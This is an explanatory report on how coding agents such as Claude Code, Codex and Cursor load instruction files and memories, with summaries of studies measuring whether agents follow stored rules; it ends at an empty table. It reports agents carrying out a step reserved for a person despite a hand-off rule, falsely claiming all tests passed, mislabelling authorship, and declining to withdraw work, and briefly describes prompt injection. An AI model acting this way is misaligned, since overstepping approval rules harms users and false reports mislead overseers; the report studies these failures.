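# Instruction files and memory as records of what users want AI agents always or never to do

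## Instruction files, memory and how an agent reads them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out by using tools to edit files, run commands, search the web or send messages. People who use agents soon find themselves repeating the same requests, so they record the ones that should always apply. Some keep a text file that the agent loads whenever it starts. Others tell the agent to remember a request and rely on it to do so. Most of the examples here come from programming because coding agents have well-documented versions of both methods.

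A *standing constraint* is a limit or requirement that the user intends to apply to all later work until they withdraw it. "Make this email shorter" is an ordinary request because it applies only to that email. A standing constraint can be a *prohibition*, which forbids an action, as in "never push to main" (pushing to main means sending changes straight into the shared version of a project's code). It can also be an *approval rule*, which allows an action only after the user agrees, as in "ask before emailing clients", or a *convention*, which sets the form of the work, as in "use the logging module for status messages, not print".

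Breaking a convention usually does little harm. If an agent prints where it should log, a reviewer can see the line and change it, but an email sent to a client without approval can't be recalled. Unlike conventions, approval rules also require the agent to work out whether the user has agreed and to what, since approval for Monday's email doesn't cover Thursday's.

Instruction files do not separate preferences from rules. The sample file in OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* lists a preference for one package installer directly above a rule to ask for confirmation before adding new production dependencies. Both are bullet points, and the software treats them alike.

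### One rule, from the file to the action

A consultant might let an agent organize her project folders and handle correspondence through an email tool. She writes one line: "Ask before emailing clients."

She can put it in an *instruction file*, a text file that the agent software loads at the start of each session. The *agent software* is the program around the model that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and applies permissions. Her rule should hold in everything she does, so it belongs in a *user-level file*, which applies to all of one user's projects. A *project-level file* applies to a single project, and colleagues on that project usually share it.

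File names and locations differ between products. The table covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent; Codex, OpenAI's coding agent; and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It draws on OpenAI's page, the current version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, and Cursor's *Rules*. The symbol ~ stands for the user's home folder.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
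| User-level | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` | User Rules in the Cursor account, or files in `~/.cursor/rules` |
| Project-level | `CLAUDE.md`; by default `AGENTS.md` only where the project has no `CLAUDE.md` | `AGENTS.md`, at most one file per directory | files in `.cursor/rules`, `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` |
| Order of loading | user-level, then project-level | user-level, then project-level | all rules at the start of the model's input |
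| When two rules conflict | the agent may follow either | the file nearest the working directory takes precedence | team rules, then project rules, then user rules |

The last row matters to the consultant. Suppose a project file contains the line "send each client the weekly status report". Under the order that Cursor and OpenAI document, this shared project line overrides her personal approval rule. Anthropic does not guarantee that either takes priority and advises users to keep the two levels consistent, though an earlier version of its page gave project rules higher priority. OpenAI explains its ordering by saying that nearer files "appear later in the combined prompt", which depends on the model giving later text more weight.

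When a user starts a session, the agent software collects the instruction files. Claude Code combines the user-level file with the project files in the working directory and every directory above it, and no file replaces another. It loads files in subdirectories only when the agent opens something there. Codex reads the files from the project's root down to the working directory once per run, so a line added during a session takes effect only after a restart. In Cursor, each project rule has a condition for when it applies. A rule marked "Always Apply" enters every conversation, while one marked "Apply Intelligently" enters only if the agent judges from a short description that it is relevant. The second setting is a poor choice for a limit on email, because the agent won't see the limit unless it first judges the rule relevant.

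A rule can be lost at this stage. If the consultant temporarily creates `~/.codex/AGENTS.override.md`, Codex reads that file instead of her usual one, so it doesn't see her line about clients until she deletes the override. Codex also stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless she raises the limit. In Claude Code, if a programmer adds a private `CLAUDE.local.md` to a project that relies on `AGENTS.md`, the agent stops reading `AGENTS.md` under the default setting. The model never receives the rule in these cases, so the failure is not the model's.

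If the rule does load, it becomes part of the *context*, all the text the model receives when it produces its next step. Models keep nothing between steps, so the agent software has to supply the whole context every time. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes the order used in Claude Code. The system prompt, written by the agent's maker, comes first. Next is a user message containing the instruction files, with the user-level file before the project-level one. The task comes after that message. Whatever the agent looks up later, such as source code or an incoming email, arrives as tool output. Codex also puts its instruction files in a user message of this kind.

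Claude Code introduces the files to the model with a preamble that ends "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Anthropic tells users that Claude treats the files as "context, not enforced configuration", with no guarantee of strict compliance. These statements are consistent because the preamble is an instruction to the model, while the warning describes what users can expect from it.

Suppose the agent has finished a report and the obvious next step is to send it. The model reads the context and produces either a question to the consultant or a call to the email tool with a recipient and a body. If it produces a call and her permission settings allow that tool, the agent software runs it, and no program checks it against the line "Ask before emailing clients". The line influences the model's choice, perhaps strongly, but it can't block the call. To block the email regardless of what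 the model produces, she needs a permission setting or a *hook*, a program that the agent software runs before or after an action and that can stop it. Cursor similarly warns teams not to rely on its rules as their only security control.

The text influences what an agent does but doesn't determine it, so researchers measure how often it works. The *compliance rate* is the number of times the agent followed a rule divided by the number of times the rule applied. Only occasions when the rule applied count, so a hundred sessions in which no client came up are no evidence that the agent would have asked.

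### What outranks what, and what a long session leaves behind

Models are trained to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which system and user messages take priority over text that tools return. According to Xu and Wu, the hierarchy is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a web page or a file so that an agent will obey it. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, tool output has no authority of its own. If a client's email to the consultant contains the sentence "no need to check with your boss, just reply to everyone", the model receives it as tool output, so it ranks below her rule, which is in a user message. The hierarchy helps her less when her rule conflicts with the project's line about weekly reports, because both are in the same message and have the same rank. Another drawback is that a line in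 an instruction file keeps its rank after it stops being true, so it outranks the evidence that it is false. A *stale rule* is a stored rule that was right when someone wrote it but no longer matches the facts or the user's wishes.

When a conversation nears the context's maximum length, the agent software replaces it with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. This is called *compaction*. The summary can leave out a detail that still matters, as the blog post *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) points out. Whether an instruction survives depends on where the user put it. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the `CLAUDE.md` at the project's root and its memory index from disk and adds them back to the context. It reloads instruction files in subdirectories only when it next opens a file there. A rule that the consultant typed only into the conversation has no copy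 on disk, so it survives only if the summary includes it. At least one user has lost a "wait for my approval" instruction that way. Anthropic advises moving such instructions into `CLAUDE.md`.

### Memory features

Instead of editing a file, the consultant may type "remember to ask me before you email clients" and rely on the agent's *memory feature*. This feature saves statements about the user or the work from one session and supplies them in later ones.

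Claude Code saves that sentence in what Anthropic calls auto memory, unless she asks for `CLAUDE.md` by name. By default, auto memory belongs to one project on one machine, so a rule she meant for all her clients applies only in the folder where she stated it. Most subagents, the helper agents to which the main agent can pass part of a job, don't receive auto memory either, so a subagent given the correspondence may start without the rule.

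Agents often write memory entries without being asked. Claude Code writes notes for itself during a session, and one of its four types of note holds the user's corrections and the approaches the user has confirmed. The model judges what will be useful later and saves nothing in some sessions. Codex creates its memories afterwards, in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the feature is off by default; once a user turns it on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, skips short ones and condenses the rest into local files. OpenAI tells users to keep required team guidance in `AGENTS.md` or other checked-in documents, and not to rely on memories alone for rules that must always apply. In August 2025 Cursor described a third arrangement, in which a second model extracted entries from the conversation while the agent worked.

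Cursor's users later got conflicting answers about whether its memory feature still existed. A reply in the forum thread *Memories not showing* said that Cursor had removed the feature from version 2.1.17 onwards and suggested exporting the entries to rules. A reply in a later thread, *Memory tool dissapeared*, said that only the screen for managing memories was gone and that the feature still worked. A user who had stored a prohibition as a memory could not tell from these replies whether the agent still received it.

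How stored entries get back to the model has a simple form. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a benchmark for the memory of chat assistants, write a user's memory as a set of statements and the prompt as that set followed by the new query:

M = {m₁, …, mₙ}  and  p = [M ‖ q]

Here M is the memory set, q is the query, p is the prompt, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. The model produces its answer from p alone. Pulipaka and colleagues treat this as the simplest case and report that many deployed systems work this way, including every memory entry in every conversation. The prompt then always contains the consultant's rule, along with her diet, her job title and whatever else the assistant has saved, relevant or not.

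Alternatively, the software can retrieve only the entries that look relevant to the query, written R(M, q), so that the prompt becomes [R(M, q) ‖ q]. This saves space and keeps her diet out of the prompt when she asks about invoices, but it can miss a rule. If the query is "finish the March report for Hartmann", which mentions neither email nor clients, a search for similar text may not return "ask before emailing clients". The agent needs that rule twenty steps later, when it decides to send the report. If the search missed the rule, the agent acts as if the user had never set it, whereas a missing fact only makes an answer less informed.

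Claude Code mixes the two methods. At the start of every session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first, of an index file named `MEMORY.md`. Details are in separate topic files, which the agent opens when it thinks it needs them. Whether the model sees the consultant's rule therefore depends on how the agent filed it. If the loaded part of the index includes "always ask before emailing clients", the model has the rule from the start, but if it includes only "notes on client communication", the model sees the rule only after the agent opens the topic file.

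Some products also let entries expire. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) describes entries that the company's agents write about a single repository (a project's folder of code with its full history), check against the current code before use and discard after 28 days. This suits a fact such as where the database settings are stored. It doesn't suit a prohibition such as "ask before emailing clients", because there is no code to check it against and the user meant it to hold until she withdrew it.

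### What people write down

For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what programmers put in their project-level files. They collected 2,303 files from 1,925 public repositories: 922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for GitHub Copilot. Half of the Claude Code files have 485 words or fewer, and the Codex files are shorter. The Claude Code files rate as difficult to read on a standard readability score. The researchers sorted the content into 16 types of instruction. Of the files they classified, 75.9% cover testing procedures, 70.8% implementation details, 68.1% architecture, 14.8% security and 14.5% performance. An earlier version of the paper gave slightly different figures, including 62.3% for build and run commands and 14.5% for security.

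The survey sorts instructions by topic, so its security figure does not measure the share of projects that set limits on their agents. An instruction under security may concern the code ("validate all input") or the agent ("never read the credentials file"), and a ban on pushing to main may appear under another topic. The survey does show that these files mostly explain how a project works. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers write few guardrails, by which they mean guidance that would make the agent's code secure or fast.

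The published counts would have missed the consultant's rule in any case, because they come from public repositories, which contain project-level files. Personal limits belong in user-level files and memories on private machines. The counts therefore cover the part of the record best suited to conventions.

Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, examined 32,564 established open-source projects in early 2026 and found configuration for an AI coding tool in 2,853 of them, under a tenth. Of these, 2,586 (90.6%) had instruction files, often and nothing else, and only 42 (about 1.5%) had hooks. Developers can also keep hooks in personal settings that never enter a repository, so more people use them than this count shows. But a team that wanted to enforce a limit on everyone would normally put the hook in the shared repository, and almost none of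 these teams had. Teams that set limits on their agents nearly always did so in text that the model may not follow.

Many limits are also missing from the text at first, because the makers recommend writing rules in reaction to errors. Anthropic's list of occasions for adding a line to `CLAUDE.md` begins with "Claude makes the same mistake a second time", and Cursor advises users to add rules only when they notice the agent repeating a mistake. This is sensible for conventions, because nobody can foresee every habit of a model, agents follow long files less reliably, and a second indentation error does no harm. But a user who follows the same advice for an approval rule writes it only after the agent has emailed two clients without approval. Claude Code can generate a starting file by analysing the project, but this file covers what can be found in the code, such as build commands and naming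 habits, and not whom the agent may write to. Memory entries that record corrections are also written only after the error.

It is unknown how many prohibitions and approval rules were written in response to incidents, because neither survey was designed to trace individual lines to what prompted them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers change these files in short bursts of small additions and seldom delete anything. That pattern is consistent with owners adding a line each time something went wrong, but also with adding one each time the project gained a feature. In either case, the absence of a rule about an action is weak evidence that the user would permit it.

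## Whether agents' commits follow the rules in real repositories

Agents' past commits can show whether they follow instruction files. A *commit* is a recorded set of changes to a project's files, and in open-source projects anyone can read them. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories. The files came from the collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues assembled for their survey. The commits came from AIDev, a public dataset of coding agents' pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project). Because instruction files change, the researchers matched each commit with the version in force when the agent made it.

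### From an instruction to a verdict

The first step was to find instructions that a program could check. A language model read every version of the files, extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and judged each by three criteria. An instruction is explicit if the file states it outright, actionable if it describes something an agent can do while changing software, and observable if someone could check it from the resulting files alone. "Name methods in camelCase" meets all three criteria. "Run the linter" isn't observable, because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran the linter, a program that checks code for errors and style.

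In the second step, the researchers had another model write scripts to check whether commits followed each of the 6,552 remaining instructions. They had no answer key to test the scripts against, so the model wrote ten scripts and ten test cases for each instruction. Each test case was a pair of invented commits, one that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two test cases correctly and at least one other script largely agreed with it. They obtained scripts for 4,123 instructions.

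Finally, they ran each script on the commits to which its instruction applied, counting only those that changed a relevant type of file. Otherwise, a script that searches for violations of a rule about Python names would find none in a commit that changes only a settings file and would report compliance. Half of the scripts had no such commits to check. The rest produced 18,594 verdicts on 2,053 rules.

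| Requirement, added to those above it | Instructions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted as a candidate | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Actionable | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Observable | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| Has an accepted script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Has at least one applicable commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

The figure for observable instructions is probably too high. When one of the researchers checked 84 of the files by hand, only 27.7% of the genuine instructions met all three criteria. The model had often accepted instructions that nobody could verify from the files.

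### Always or never

Voria and colleagues calculated a compliance rate for each rule across the commits to which it applied. The mean of these rates is 59.8%, with every rule weighted equally regardless of how many commits it applied to.

Agents followed most rules either always or never. They followed 1,116 rules (54.4%) in every applicable commit, 766 (37.3%) in none, and 171 (8.3%) in some. The mean rate of 59.8% therefore doesn't describe a typical rule, since 54.4 of those points come from rules that agents always followed. Someone with ten such rules should expect five or six to hold and three or four to have no visible effect, and can learn little about the others by checking a few.

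This pattern arises partly because many rules had few applicable commits. The median rule had only three, and the 540 rules with exactly one could only have rates of 0% or 100%. But when Voria and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 819 rules with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. If agents had an independent 60% chance of following each rule at each commit, only about 9% of rules with five applicable commits would have been at an extreme.

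Two differences between groups passed the same check. Agents followed rules about implementation details, which are mostly coding conventions, more often than rules about testing (63.6% against 49.2% on average). Copilot's commits complied more often than Claude Code's (66.0% against 52.2%). Both differences are small, with a Cliff's delta of about 0.15. Cliff's delta is the probability that a rule from one group has a higher compliance rate than a rule from the other, minus the probability that it has a lower one. The comparison between agents doesn't adjust for the mix of rule categories, so Copilot's higher rate may also reflect the kinds of rules in its files.

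Rules about the development process, such as how to name branches or format commit messages, had a mean compliance rate of only 34.0%. This category is the closest to "never push to main", so the figure is relevant here, but it rests on little data. Only seven of these rules had five or more applicable commits, and the difference from other categories was no longer statistically significant when the researchers required at least three commits per rule. Copilot's lead over Codex lost significance in the same way.

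### How far the scripts can be trusted

One of the researchers read a sample of 94 accepted scripts and judged that 67 (71.3%) checked what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. If an instruction file illustrates a naming rule with one file name, a faulty script may mark every other correct name as a violation, which makes compliance look too low.

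Other errors make compliance look too high. Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% report compliance for a commit that contains nothing relevant. The filter removes many of these cases, but it works by file type, so a change to an unrelated Python file can still count as following a rule about Python tests. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict scripts have the opposite effect and that they can't calculate the net effect. They are therefore too confident when they call their non-compliance figure a floor because of these false passes.

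These errors also tend to produce extreme rates. A script that checks for the wrong file name will fail nearly every commit, and one that accepts anything will pass them all. Requiring more commits per rule doesn't help, because a faulty script makes the same mistake on each one. Still, faulty scripts are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If 71.3% of the scripts for the 819 better-tested rules are faithful, then even if every faulty script gave an extreme rate, about four in five of the faithful ones must have done so too. The scripts also check each changed file in full, so an old violation can count against an agent every time it edits that file. The split between rules that agents always follow and rules they never follow is probably real, but the size of each group is much less certain.

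An agent's commits can follow a rule without the rule having caused the behaviour. For example, an agent that writes method names in camelCase by default would comply with a camelCase rule even if it had never been given one. Testing whether a rule changes behaviour requires an experiment with and without it, such as the one on a single rule in 1,650 coding sessions.

The commits are also old by the standards of these products. Voria and colleagues don't give their dates, but they probably date from January to July 2025, when Claude Code and Codex had only just come out. Li, Zhang and Hassan built the dataset, AIDev, from pull requests created up to 22 June 2025, starting their search at 1 January for Copilot, 24 February for Claude Code and 16 May for Codex (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026),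 a later selection from the dataset runs to 30 July 2025. The 59.8% applies to that generation of agents, and Voria and colleagues report it by product without saying which models were running.

### What a finished commit can't show

If an instruction file contains the line "ask before adding a new dependency" and an agent commits a change that adds one, the commit can't show whether the user agreed beforehand. A commit also can't show whether the agent read a credentials file while working or sent an email afterward.

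Voria and colleagues deliberately excluded such rules by requiring observability. Instructions about building and running the software made up 8.8% of the explicit and actionable instructions but 2.9% of the observable ones. Security rules were already scarce, and only 18 reached the final comparison. The 59.8% figure therefore mostly reflects conventions.

Some compliance also doesn't show up in commits, because an agent that stops when a rule requires it may not commit anything. In other cases, a developer may have noticed a violation and made the agent fix it before committing, so the commit follows the rule only because the developer intervened.

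*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 823 policies from the documentation of 12 repositories, with programs that check the agent's actions as well as its final code. Agents violated 43.1% of the policies that applied. Nearly half of the violations happened during the work, so an inspection of the finished commits could have missed them.

### Bans, disclosure and work reserved for people

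Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, recorded whole sessions, so they could see what an agent read, ran and asked. They used rules that open-source projects have written to cope with large numbers of AI-generated contributions. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, consists of 106 real issues (mostly reported bugs) from 49 repositories, each paired with one rule:

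- A ban forbids AI-generated contributions.
- A disclosure duty requires contributors to state that they used AI.
- A verification gate requires certain checks before submission.
- A hand-off rule reserves a step for a person, such as opening the pull request. It is the closest of the four to an approval rule.

The researchers first had each agent work in the unchanged repository. They then ran most of the issues again with a one-sentence reminder that the project had a policy on AI contributions, and again with the rule quoted in `AGENTS.md`. If an agent had broken the rule in its first run, they also told it which clause it had broken and asked it to correct the submission. The table omits the reminder runs because the reminder generally had less effect than the quotation. The feedback rows count both the runs that complied from the start and those that the agent corrected after feedback.

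| Type of rule | Help given | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | after feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclosure | unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | after feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
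| Verification | unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | after feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Hand-off | unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | rule quoted | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| | after feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents working unaided almost never looked up the rules. Projects often put these rules in a contributing guide, which agent software doesn't load automatically. Excluding issues whose rule was in a file the software does load, agents opened the file containing the rule in 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%). Of the 248 violations in those runs, 242 occurred when the agent hadn't opened that file. GPT-5.5's 92% on verification therefore comes mostly from a habit of running tests, and it stayed at 92% when the researchers quoted the rule.

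Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents with disclosure but did little for bans or verification, so agents overlooking the rule can't explain all of these failures. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues say that reminders, quotations and feedback raised verification to between 90% and 100%, but their results support this only for feedback.

Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, which is why feedback raised GPT-5.3-Codex's disclosure rate only to 55%. Agents also sometimes wrote that all tests had passed when the command log contained no matching test. A reader of the finished contribution could not have told that this claim was false.

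No agent obeyed a ban without help. When `AGENTS.md` quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs, and the other agents never declined. When agents were asked afterwards to withdraw their contributions, GPT-5.5 never did, and the most compliant agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, did so in 7 of 30 runs. Yang and colleagues argue that agents accept instructions that add a step to their work but resist instructions that undo it. They suggest that training may never have rewarded agents for stopping, though they didn't test this.

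These zeros don't directly show how agents treat a user's own prohibitions. The ban comes from the project, while the user has asked for a fix, so an agent that refuses is disobeying its user. The runs also took place in a sandbox, where a commit and a written description counted as submission. An agent might reasonably prepare a patch and let the user decide whether to send it. A ban on AI contributions also rules out the whole task, whereas an agent that may not push to main can still finish the work on another branch.

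The hand-off result is closer to the consultant's rule about emailing clients, because the agent only had to stop and ask. No agent did so in any of the 37 unaided runs. Yang and colleagues have no estimates for quoted hand-off rules, apparently because the rule was already in a file that the agent loads at the start in these repositories. If so, the agents had the rule in context and performed the reserved step anyway. But each agent had only nine or ten valid runs, and zero in nine is compatible with a true rate of stopping to ask as high as 33.6%. Feedback repaired three of DeepSeek's nine runs and none of the other agents' runs. Because feedback comes after the violation, even effective feedback would be too late to stop an email from being sent.

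### Following a file that doesn't help

An agent can also follow an instruction file without doing the task any better. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 programming tasks from popular repositories and 138 from less known repositories whose developers had written instruction files. They used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted the tasks without an instruction file and with one generated by a model, and attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own file as well. A task counted as solved if the resulting code passed all the tests.

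Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set (p = 0.87) and 2% on the second (p = 0.37), while the developers' files raised it by 2.4% (p = 0.21). None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files raised the cost by 20% and 23% on the two sets, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

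Agents used tools far more often when an instruction file named them, which is hard to explain unless the files influenced the agents. When a file named uv, a tool for installing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because they leave out how often an agent should have used a tool and didn't. They also concern an easy kind of convention, in which the file names a tool that suits the job.

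That influence explains much of the extra cost. With an instruction file, agents ran more tests and read more of the repository. Many instruction files included an overview of the code, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. In the ICLR 2026 conference version of their paper, Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder and that people should write only minimal requirements.

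In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) obtained a similar result with newer models in July 2026. He ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, from three repositories, for 288 evaluated runs in total. The agent received no instruction file, the full file in its prompt, or a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Claude Code solved 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of the tasks under these conditions, respectively, and Codex solved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%.

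The study had so few tasks that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference as large as 30 percentage points. The near misses he examined are more informative. In those, the agent had chosen the wrong design or connected a check incorrectly, and no fact about the project in an instruction file would have prevented these mistakes.

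Passing tests is also a poor measure of a file's value when its owner wrote it to limit the agent. An instruction like "Ask before emailing clients" works by making the agent wait, so it will never help the agent finish a report sooner. Even for ordinary guidance, the pass rate can fail to measure what the owner wanted. The file in one of Khatri's three repositories included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt, and the average attempt took 2,689 seconds. With the file in its prompt, those averages fell to 2.44 runs and 2,066 seconds. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, and the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the warning saved about ten minutes per attempt without changing how many tasks the agent solved.

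## A single rule tested in 1,650 coding sessions

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether a rule changes what an agent does by giving Claude Code the same tasks with and without the rule. The experiment covered one rule in 1,650 sessions and varied the length and layout of the instruction files around it to see whether either mattered.

The rule required the agent to put the comment `// @tracked` on the first line of every function it wrote or changed, for an internal audit system. (A function is a block of code that does one job, and a comment is a note the computer ignores.) After each session, a program compared the code with the original to find the new or changed functions, 16,050 in all, and checked each one for the comment. Most sessions used Sonnet 4.6 on a template for building websites. Each version of the instruction files got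 50 sessions, ten on each of five programming tasks.

### What the marker can stand for

An agent has no reason to write `// @tracked` unless someone asks for it. The comment didn't appear in any of the 1,669 functions from sessions without an instruction file, so the rule explains its appearance in the other sessions. A program can detect the comment reliably. It is also too simple to misunderstand, but Sonnet 4.6 still left it out of more than a third of the functions.

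The result depends on whether one counts functions or whole sessions. Sonnet 4.6 marked about 63% of functions but marked every function in only 34% of sessions. A check of whole commits, like the one Voria and colleagues ran, would have given a result closer to 34%.

This rule is a convention that is easy to follow. The agent only has to write one line, which never interferes with the task, and the rule comes up 15 times or more in a typical long session. A rule such as "Ask before emailing clients" may come up once, after an hour of other work, and the agent then has to recognize the occasion and stop. Yang and colleagues found that agents add a step more readily than they give up work, so results for the marker may overstate how well agents follow prohibitions and approval rules. McMillan also warns that the rates don't carry over to other rules.

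### Length, position, extra files and a contradiction

For Sonnet 4.6, the table gives the share of functions with the marker. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the feature had no effect.

| Feature varied | Compliance rate | p |
|---|---|---|
| Length of `CLAUDE.md` | 25 lines: 60.0%; 100: 65.2%; 250: 67.7%; 500: 64.0% | 0.16 |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | line 2: 67.7%; 63: 63.2%; 128: 64.0%; 187: 64.0%; 250: 61.8% | 0.83 |
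| Number of files | `CLAUDE.md` alone: 67.7%; with `AGENTS.md`: 68.2%; with `AGENTS.md` and two files in subdirectories: 61.7% | 0.19 |
| Contradicting rule in `AGENTS.md` | absent: 63.7%; present: 64.1% | 0.76 |

None of the four features had a detectable effect. The shortest file had the lowest rate, though that difference could be chance. The contradicting rule, which told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, made no measurable difference, at least in this form.

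A result like this can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. To distinguish these, McMillan calculated Bayes factors for length and for the contradiction. A Bayes factor here compares how well the data are predicted by an effect and by no effect. The factors were 0.096 for length and 0.053 for the contradiction, so the data were about 10 and 19 times more likely if there is no effect. These ratios depend on the effect size expected beforehand. Under the assumption least favourable to "no effect", they drop to about five, which is still moderate support for it.

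The results for position and number of files have no such support. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom, or adding files in subdirectories, was associated with a drop of about six points, and the experiment can't rule out a real effect of that size or smaller. The experiment also had only a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of length, so the conclusion about length rests mainly on the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor applies to a steady rise or fall as files grow, not to a best length in the middle.

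### Differences between tasks and models

The task mattered much more than the file. The agent marked 71.3% of the functions when it built a new analytics page, but only 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Both tasks produced about 15 to 18 functions per session. The sidebar was the only task of its kind and differed from the analytics page in other ways too, so this comparison can't establish that agents follow rules less often when they edit old code. On two small tasks that produced about one function each, the rate was above 80%.

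Opus 4.6, the more capable model at the time, did worse than Sonnet 4.6 with the same file (54.9% against 67.7%). Sonnet 4.6 fell to 56.7% on a larger codebase. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code that turned on extended reasoning by default, so the improvement may come from the model, the software or the reasoning.

Another problem with the 82% is that it excludes 18 of the 100 Opus 4.7 sessions with an instruction file, because in those the agent replied with a question and wrote no code. Nearly all sessions without code, including those with no instruction file, came from two tasks, one of them the sidebar. If the sidebar is also hard for Opus 4.7, excluding some of the sidebar sessions would raise the model's average.

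### Decline within a session

As the agent wrote more functions in a session, it became less likely to mark the next one. This was the largest effect in the experiment, though McMillan hadn't planned to test it. The odds ratio was 0.944 per function (95% confidence interval 0.937 to 0.951).

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the agent keeps a rule 80% of the time at the start of a session, the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Each further function multiplies them by 0.944, so after ten functions:

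4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 0.562 ≈ 2.25

Odds of 2.25 correspond to a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%. After twenty functions it would be about 56%.

No actual session follows this smooth curve. The figure averages over tasks that behaved very differently:

- On the analytics page, the odds ratio was 0.831. An agent that started at 80% would be at about 39% after ten functions.
- On the sidebar, it was 0.955.
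- When the agent added a login system, there was no overall decline. For one common type of file, the rate dropped from 90% to 55% and then recovered to 84%.

Two thirds of the sessions had at least one omission, and the first typically came at the fourth function. After that, the agent still marked 55% of the functions, so it followed the rule on and off rather than abandoning it.

A pattern noticed in the data is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance, because any large dataset contains some striking pattern. This one is far too strong to be random noise, and it appeared in the same direction on the larger codebase and on Opus 4.6. Its cause is still uncertain because agents don't write functions in random order, and the small helper functions that come late in a task may be ones where they tend to omit comments anyway. McMillan found that the mix of functions changed over a session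 and couldn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of time.

Each session also consisted of a single request, with no follow-up from a user. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges by running 11 models in Claude Code through software projects in which a simulated user sent 5 to 10 messages. Every model's compliance fell as the session went on. Opus 4.6 satisfied 82.4% of the constraints in the first two turns and 76.2% in turns nine and ten, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.6% to 58.2%. Later turns could add new constraints, so these drops probably reflect both a longer session and a longer list of rules. Rules in the project's instruction file held up better than rules in the user's messages, which is a reason to put a standing constraint in the file rather than in a message.

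*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports a preregistered test of whether agents become less likely to follow rules over a three-step task. The test used newer agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and its result was inconclusive.

The consultant's rule about clients applies at the last step of the job, when the agent sends the report. If the decline also affects approval rules, the agent is least likely to follow her rule at that point. None of these experiments tested an approval rule.

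### The same marker on later models

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) reused the marker on newer models. They took 86 programming tasks from Gloaguen and colleagues' collection and added the rule as the last line of each project's instruction file. They varied the rule's wording and did not test length or decline. The direct version said to add the comment to every function. Other versions gave a reason for the rule, began with "If you add or modify a Python function", or began with "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". A session counted as compliant only if every function had the marker.

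| Model and agent software | Direct | With a reason | "If you ..." | "Never ... without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
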